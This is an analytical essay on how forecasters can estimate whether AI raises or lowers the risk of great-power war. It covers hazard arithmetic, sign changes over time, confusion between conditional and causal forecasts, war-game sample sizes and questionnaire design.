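There is a decent case for stating AI's effect as a multiple, since a hazard cannot fall below zero and a war usually needs several things to go wrong in sequence, so changes in the separate steps multiply. But the hazards from separate routes to war add up, so AI could raise the total tenfold through one route but might have to change several to cut it tenfold. In the three-route example, AI could raise the total tenfold by multiplying the hazard of preventive attack by 46. Eliminating misjudgement, the largest of the three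 hazards, would cut the total only from 0.5% to 0.2%. To cut it to 0.05%, AI would have to reduce the hazard from all three routes, or strengthen something they have in common, such as leaders' willingness to step back at the last moment.

The structure of the problem therefore leaves more room for very large rises than for very large falls, which supports Cotton-Barratt's conclusion but not the even odds. A hazard of 5% a year would mean a great-power war about every twenty years, two and a half times the rate of the past five centuries, even though the great powers now have nuclear weapons to deter one another. Cotton-Barratt offers the even odds only as a view from far outside the subject, before turning to the causes of war. The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends mainly on the probability of the extreme rise, which has to come from evidence about what AI does.

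### Should the burden of proof lie on one side?

An analyst with little evidence might still presume that the sign is positive, meaning that AI raises the risk of war, because a random change to something that works is more likely to break it than to improve it. The great powers have avoided war with one another since 1945 under arrangements that they came to understand over decades. Rapid change could remove some of those arrangements before leaders know which ones mattered.

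Most of the practitioners surveyed for *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) share this presumption. Of 111 respondents, 54% said AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, 7% said it would reduce the risk, and 27% were unsure. The remaining 12% mostly answered that it depends, for example on how states use AI and which country has the advantage. IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, asked experts how several new technologies would affect arms races and crises between the United States and its two nuclear rivals, and called the combined effect "negative multiplicity".

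These answers are weaker evidence than the majorities suggest. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked only about the direction of the effect, so a respondent who expected a tiny increase counts as much as one who expected a large one. Escalation also includes much that stops short of war. Asked how AI would reshape conflict, only 23% of the same respondents chose new conflict between great powers, while 32% were unsure and 15% expected no significant change. Of all respondents, 87% had worked for the government of one of the two rivals.

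The case against the presumption is that states adapt. The peace since 1945 has survived the hydrogen bomb, intercontinental missiles, spy satellites and the collapse of one of the two superpowers. Early and Gartzke's point that governments take new weapons into account when they bargain would apply to AI as well.

Sorokin and Winter's model is an extreme case of this, because both sides fully offset any change in how dangerous escalation is. That result casts doubt on the value of hotlines, and equally on the claim that faster weapons must make war more likely. If adaptation is usually this thorough, most technologies have little net effect, and a long list of dangers mainly shows how much states have to adapt to.

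But both sides in the model know exactly how dangerous each step is. Rapid progress in AI would take away that knowledge, at least for a while. A government that still thinks it has twenty minutes to identify an incoming missile when it has eight will not give in any sooner. The argument from a working peace is therefore strongest during years of fast change, when a presumption in favour of a positive sign seems reasonable. The argument from adaptation is strongest once states have had time to learn, and the presumption then seems hard to justify. Any such presumption should be weak enough for a few good measurements to overturn it.

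### When the sign changes

If adaptation takes time, AI could raise the risk of war in one decade and lower it in the next. To draw this, Bolt, van der Gaag and Renooij (2003), in *Introducing Situational Influences in QPNs*, replace the question mark on some arrows with a "situational" sign, which holds only for the current state of the diagram and may change when that state does. Software that finds missile launchers might have a minus while it can only count them for a treaty, and a plus once it can target them all.

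The sign of the estimate depends partly on who has the technology. Kroenig (2021), in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, treats geopolitics as central and advises the United States and its allies to keep their lead in innovation and to keep destabilising technologies away from states that want to overturn the existing order. On this view, the same system could lower the risk of war in American hands (a minus sign) and raise it in Chinese hands (a plus sign). A strategist in Beijing would probably reverse the signs, and if each side acts on its own view, the resulting race also affects the risk and needs its own sign. Nelson considers the spread of a technology less dangerous in itself, and expects stabilising effects to be more likely if arms control accompanies that spread and limits what weapons can do rather than how many there are.

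Suppose that for five years AI multiplies the hazards of misjudgement, preventive attack and accident by 0.9, 3 and 1.5. The total hazard is then 0.72% a year, compared with 0.5% without AI. Suppose that after those five years intelligence improves, the fear of a decisive lead fades and armed forces learn to handle their systems. The multipliers fall to 0.4, 1 and 0.8, and the total hazard drops to 0.30% a year.

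| Forecast period | Risk of war without AI | Risk of war with AI | AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.48% | 3.55% | +1.07 points |
| 10 years | 4.89% | 4.99% | +0.10 points |
| 20 years | 9.54% | 7.80% | −1.74 points |

Three forecasters who shared all these assumptions could report that AI makes war more likely, that it makes almost no difference or that it makes war less likely, depending on the period they covered. The ten-year figure is the most misleading of the three. A contribution of a tenth of a point makes AI seem to hardly matter, when AI raises the risk in five of those years and lowers it by nearly as much in the other five.

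A government that saw only the twenty-year total might also overlook the value of reducing the early risk. AI lowers the total risk in this example, but a policy that kept the hazard at its ordinary level for the first five years, without delaying the later improvement, would lower it by another percentage point. A lower risk in the second decade also would not compensate the victims of a war in the first.

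### How to report a signed estimate

A single best guess leaves out most of this, as does saying only that AI raises or lowers the risk. A more useful report would give the median effect, the mean effect and the probability that the effect is negative. It would also state the threshold for war, the period and the comparison world.

The three numbers can support different conclusions. In the first three-route example, AI halves the hazard from misjudgement and raises the hazard from accidents by a fifth. An analyst might be unsure only about AI's effect on the hazard from preventive attack. The table shows this analyst's beliefs and the result over 25 years, given a risk of 11.8% without AI.

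| Multiplier for preventive attack | Probability | Annual hazard with AI | AI's contribution over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.37% | −2.9 points |
| 2 | 40% | 0.47% | −0.7 points |
| 3 | 25% | 0.57% | +1.5 points |
| 8 | 15% | 1.07% | +11.8 points |

The median contribution is −0.7 percentage points, and there is a 60% chance that AI lowers the risk. But the mean is +1.3 points, because the unlikely case in which AI makes preventive attack eight times more likely adds far more risk than the more likely cases remove. A journalist who asks whether AI will make great-power war more likely should hear that it probably won't. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention should rely more on the mean, because it weights each possible change in risk by its probability.

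The report should give both the mean and the median, because the mean alone would overstate how much this analyst agrees with the pessimists, and the median alone would hide the reason to worry. Setting every negative contribution to zero before averaging would raise the mean from 1.3 to almost 2.2 points.

The mean is also the least stable of the three numbers. If the analyst moved ten percentage points of probability from a multiplier of 8 to a multiplier of 3, the mean would fall from +1.3 to +0.3 points, while the median and the 60% would not change. Evidence about extreme cases is the hardest to get, so two careful analysts may well differ by that much. If the analyst publishes the whole table of beliefs, a reader who thinks 15% is too high or too low can substitute another figure and recalculate the results.

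## Can forecasts measure AI's effect?

Anyone who wants real figures will probably start with a published forecast of war, which already includes the effect the forecaster expects AI to have. Suppose the forecast is 6% and AI's risk ratio is 1.5. The risk without AI is then 6/1.5 = 4%, and AI adds two percentage points. Multiplying the 6% by 1.5 to get 9% would count AI's effect twice.

It is easy to count AI's effect more than once because few forecasters state what they assume about AI. Clare's forecast is an exception, since 80,000 Hours gives AI's potential to upset the balance of power as one reason for it. Another reason is the growing tension between the great powers, which includes competition over AI. Someone who raised this forecast to account for tension, and then raised it again for AI, would count part of AI's effect three times.

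Correcting a forecast for AI's effect is justified only for the part the forecaster missed. If the risk of war without AI is 4% and AI multiplies it by 1.5, but the forecaster assumed 1.2, the forecast would be 4.8%. Multiplying that by 1.5/1.2 = 1.25 gives the correct risk, 6%.

Historical base rates exclude AI's effect, but they come from a world that differed from ours in many other ways. For most of the past five centuries nobody had nuclear weapons, and 80,000 Hours notes that under a tenth of countries were democracies in 1945, compared with about half today. An analyst who compared Clare's forecast of about 1.3% a year with the historical rate of about 2% would conclude that AI had cut the risk by a third. If the analyst instead used Clare's lower, long-run estimate of 0.8% a year as the baseline, AI would seem to have raised the risk by about 60%. Both conclusions are wrong, because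 the gaps also reflect different thresholds for war and everything else Clare took into account, such as the war in Ukraine.

Following one forecast over time doesn't isolate AI's effect either. In June 2023 the crowd on Metaculus gave a 17% chance of a war between the United States and China before 2035, and by November 2025, after major advances in AI, it gave 15%. The implied annual risk rose from about 1.6% to 1.8%, because the total chance fell only slightly while more than two of the original eleven and a half years passed without a war. That small rise could have come from trade disputes, events around Taiwan or a change in who was forecasting.

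### Why a conditional forecast is not an effect

Forecasters can also answer questions that mention AI directly. In a "conditional pair" on Metaculus, they estimate the chance of an event if some condition holds and if it doesn't. After the deadline, Metaculus scores the forecast whose condition came true and cancels the other. Forecasters could estimate the chance of great-power war if AI progress slows and if it doesn't, and the difference between the two estimates might look like AI's effect.

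Comparing forecasts of war with and without an AI slowdown can be badly misleading. Suppose that war over Taiwan has a 10% chance and always slows AI, because it stops production at the island's chip plants. Suppose also that AI slows for other reasons in 20% of the worlds without a war, and that slower AI has no effect on the risk of war. The table shows the outcomes in 100 such worlds.

| | War | No war | Chance of war |
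|---|---|---|---|
| AI slows | 10 | 18 | 10/28 = 36% |
| AI does not slow | 0 | 72 | 0/72 = 0% |

The same ten of the 100 worlds would have a war whether a government slowed AI in all of them or prevented every slowdown it could. A forecaster who understood this situation perfectly would still put the chance of war at 36% if AI slows and 0% if it doesn't. A government that read the difference as an effect would think slowing AI extremely dangerous. Researchers who study causes write the chance of war when someone deliberately slows AI as P(war | do(slow AI)). Here it is 10%, while P(war | slow AI) is 36%.

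The 36% is still the right figure when slow AI progress is used as evidence of whether a war has happened. For example, an insurer who had been cut off from the news and learned only that AI progress had slowed should put the chance that there has been a war at 36%.

One remedy is to choose a condition that is settled before the outcome, for example by asking whether AI slows in 2027 and whether a war begins after 2027. A war in 2030 cannot slow AI in 2027, but something else may influence both the slowdown and the risk of war. Suppose again that the slowdown itself has no effect on the risk of war, and that relations between the great powers are equally likely to be good or bad. When relations are good, the powers have a 60% chance of agreeing to slow AI and a 2% chance of going to war. When relations are bad, both chances are 10%.

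The chance of war given a slowdown is then (0.5 × 0.6 × 2% + 0.5 × 0.1 × 10%)/0.35 = 3.1%. Without a slowdown it is (0.5 × 0.4 × 2% + 0.5 × 0.9 × 10%)/0.65 = 7.5%. The slowdown seems to cut the risk by more than half, because friendly governments are more likely to agree to one. Selection makes slowing AI look protective here, although it made slowing AI look dangerous in the Taiwan example. A real conditional forecast could contain both distortions, and nobody could tell from the two percentages which was larger.

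Asking about good and bad relations separately would solve the problem in this example, since the risk is 2% under good relations and 10% under bad ones, with or without a slowdown. In practice, forecasters would have to do the same for everything that influences both AI and war, including economic crises, elections and leaders' personalities.

### What published work compares

The ordinary war questions on Metaculus have no comparison world, so their forecasts cannot show whether AI raises or lowers the risk of war. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster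 1%.

Participants also estimated how that risk would change if certain events happened or governments adopted certain policies. The comparison worlds therefore differ by one event or policy, and the estimated risk could rise, fall or stay the same. The headline results concern wars, the spread of nuclear weapons and safety measures, not AI as a whole, but one of them bears on AI's effect. The median participant thought that making ballistic missile submarines easier to detect would not change the risk. This is at odds with the fear that AI will undermine second-strike capability by finding submarines. However, it is only an opinion, and it concerns catastrophe, not war of any size. Many participants may also have taken "more detectable" to mean a modest improvement in detection, whereas the greatest fear is of a breakthrough.

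The answers about Taiwan show why such results are hard to interpret. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade by 2030 and thought an invasion would roughly double the forecast of catastrophe. For an expert who held all the median views, the risk would rise from 5% to 10%. But the 5% already includes the chance of an invasion. If *x* is the risk without one, 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × *x* = 5%, so *x* is 3.3%. The risk with an invasion is therefore three times the risk without one. Comparing a forecast for "rapid AI" with the forecaster's overall forecast would likewise understate the difference between rapid and slower AI.

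The results for policies may mix conditional and causal answers. The median expert thought a secure crisis communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would lower the risk by 25%. Williams and colleagues define this figure as the change in risk "conditional on policy implementation". Governments that set up such a network would probably be on better terms already, so some of the 25% could reflect those better relations rather than the network's effect. The experts also thought $500 million of funding would raise the chance of getting the network from 15% to 25%. A donor needs to know what the network would do in cases where governments set it up only because of the money, and it might lower the risk less in those cases.

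The institute's 2026 survey on AI compared rapid with slow progress, but its question about AI-related catastrophe gave forecasters no way to answer that AI lowers the risk. The survey again asked forecasters to assume a given speed of progress. A great-power war in the early 2030s would make rapid progress less likely, so forecasters who assume rapid progress have partly assumed that no such war happens.

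The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) does not use a single comparison world, because it aims to help governments act across several possible futures for AI. It calculates risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence and finds that AI may affect all three. Any of them could fall, and the federation recommends using AI to strengthen defences, but its main examples are increases, such as more capable attackers and less time to respond.

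The product of the three factors measures expected harm, not the chance of war. If AI made great-power war 20% less likely but each war 50% more destructive, expected harm would rise by a fifth (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2). Someone who took "AI increases the risk" to mean that war had become more likely would then have the wrong sign. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that technology has made war less likely but more destructive since 1945.

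*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* compares two worlds in which AI advances, one with more small wars than the other. One of its models includes a multiplier for how small wars affect relations between great powers, where 1 means no effect and values below 1 are possible. The paper calls an increase in proxy wars "somewhat likely", but adds that the increase may be small and that AI tools for early warning and communication could offset part of it.

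The paper draws on the British government's vocabulary for intelligence assessments, in which "likely" means a 55% to 75% chance. "Somewhat likely" is not a term on that scale. The paper applies these terms only to the direction of a change. Suppose there is a 70% chance that AI raises some risk by 1% and a 30% chance that it lowers it by 10%. An increase is likely, but the average change is 0.7 × 1% − 0.3 × 10% = −2.3%. A judgment about direction therefore cannot be used as a risk ratio in a calculation.

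We cannot estimate the missing sizes from history. The paper acknowledges that the Cold War produced dozens of proxy wars and that none became a direct war between the superpowers. If there were 50, that record would still be statistically consistent with a chance of escalation of up to about 6% per war. The paper's explanation is that the pressure to escalate was high but the superpowers managed it well. For example, it notes that American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, and that people checked and ruled out each one. Estimating the sign of AI's effect would require knowing, among other things, whether AI would help or hinder that checking.

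### What simulations can add

The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* presents forecasting as a complement to formal models, scenarios and war games. An advantage of war games over conditional forecasts is that organisers can randomly choose which teams have AI. If enough teams play the same crisis with and without it, selection cannot explain a difference in how often they go to war. The games without AI are the comparison world, and the results could show that AI makes war either more or less frequent. Even a realistic exercise lacks this comparison if every team has AI.

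Detecting a small effect would take thousands of games. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 5% and a 6% risk of war, organisers would need about 8,000 games with AI and 8,000 without. They could use fewer games by starting in the middle of a crisis, when war is much more likely. If AI raised the chance of war from 40% to 50%, about 400 games of each type would be enough. But such games, like Lin-Greenberg's games about drones, cannot show whether AI changes the number of crises.

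Using language models as players makes it practical to run thousands of games. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, compares the weaknesses of such players with those of people. Averaging results across different people removes some of their personal quirks, though never all, while averaging repeated games with the same model removes only its random variation. If the model is too quick to escalate, a thousand games will give a very precise estimate of escalation that is still too high.

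### How to ask forecasters for the effect

A better study would begin by describing an intervention and when it takes effect. The condition "if AI progress is slow" leaves each forecaster to imagine why it is slow. A question could specify that from 1 January 2028 the best AI systems improve at half the expected speed for ten years, because researchers run out of good ideas, and that governments learn this within a year. It should also state that everything up to that date is the same in both worlds. These conditions rule out a war or a treaty as the cause of the slowdown but let governments respond to it.

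Forecasters also need to say what they mean by "the expected speed." The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes people who think AI is overhyped, people who see it as a powerful but normal technology, and people who expect it to become autonomous and perhaps uncontrollable. Someone in the first group may see little difference between the two worlds because they expect AI to disappoint in both. Unless each forecaster describes the AI they expect, readers could mistake a disagreement about technology for a disagreement about war.

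Each forecaster should estimate the risk both with normal AI progress and with slower progress. If separate groups made the two estimates, differences between the groups could hide AI's effect. In the nuclear survey, the medians for experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of five for the same world. Forecasters who give both estimates may feel that they ought to report a difference, so the instructions should make clear that reporting no difference is acceptable, and half the forecasters should start with the slower world.

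Forecasters should estimate the two risks separately, rather than "the additional risk from AI", so that the difference can be negative. They should also avoid whole percentages, because answers rounded to 5% and 6% could reflect beliefs that differ by anything from zero to two percentage points. It would be better to ask them in how many of 10,000 such worlds at least two of the United States, China, Russia and India fight a war with 1,000 or more battle deaths in a year before 2038.

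Researchers should calculate the ratio as well as the difference. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, experts and superforecasters disagreed greatly about how likely a nuclear catastrophe is, but they gave similar estimates of the proportion by which a package of six policies would reduce the risk. The median expert estimated 50%, and the median superforecaster 42%. Given each group's median forecast of the risk, those reductions equal 2.5 percentage points for the experts and about 0.4 for the superforecasters. People who disagree about the risk of great-power war might similarly agree on roughly how much AI multiplies it. Some of the agreement in the survey might be superficial, though, because "about half" is a natural answer for anyone who is unsure.

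The same forecasters should then estimate AI's contribution through each channel. RAND's list of six pathways is a convenient start, but all six lead towards war, so the questionnaire also needs channels that prevent war, such as better intelligence and verification. It should describe both kinds of channel in equal detail. Psychologists have found that people tend to give an event a higher probability when its causes are listed separately, so a questionnaire with six routes to war and a single item called "benefits" would raise the estimate.

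Suppose a forecaster expects war in 500 of 10,000 worlds with slower AI and in 600 with normal progress, a difference of +100. The table shows the same forecaster's answers by channel.

| Channel | Change in the number of worlds with a war |
|---|---|
| Fear of a rival's future lead | +150 |
| Less time to decide | +50 |
| Cheaper military operations | +40 |
| Better intelligence | −60 |
| Verification | −20 |
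| Total | +160 |

The channels add up to 160, while the forecaster's direct answer was 100. Two of the channels may overlap, so that some wars caused by fear and haste together appear twice. Or the forecaster may have in mind a benefit that the table leaves out, such as faster economic growth, or may have given the direct answer carelessly. The researchers should show the forecaster the gap and ask for an explanation and, if necessary, new answers. They should not force the totals to match, because channels can strengthen or weaken one another. But if a forecaster cannot explain a large gap, the researchers have reason to give that forecaster's numbers less weight.

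Asking an ordinary conditional question alongside the causal one would also help. In the Taiwan example, a good forecaster would answer 36% and 0% to the conditional question, and 10% for both worlds under an intervention. The difference between the two pairs of answers would show how much of the apparent effect came from war slowing AI. If a forecaster gave the same pair of answers to both questions, the researchers should check that the forecaster understood how the questions differ.

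A government choosing between policies needs forecasts of more than war. The Carnegie Endowment's (2025) pilot study on forecasting nuclear use quotes an account of the Cuban Missile Crisis in which hawks favoured whatever seemed most likely to get the missiles removed, even at a small risk of disaster, while doves tried to keep the risk of nuclear war as low as possible. A forecast of war alone would have been enough only for the doves, because the hawks also needed to know how likely each policy was to get the missiles removed. Forecasters studying slower AI could also estimate how likely China is to gain control of Taiwan without a fight, since some governments would accept a slightly higher risk of war to prevent that.

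Researchers cannot check even a well-designed study's main answer against events, because only one of the two worlds it compares will exist. If a war begins in 2033, nobody will observe whether it would have begun with slower AI. Reciprocal scoring can give forecasters an incentive to think hard by rewarding them for predicting the median answer of another skilled group. Williams and colleagues examined such scores as one possible influence on their participants' forecasts. But the method rewards agreement, so if every group overlooks the same way AI affects the risk of war, they can all score well and be wrong about whether AI raises or lowers that risk.
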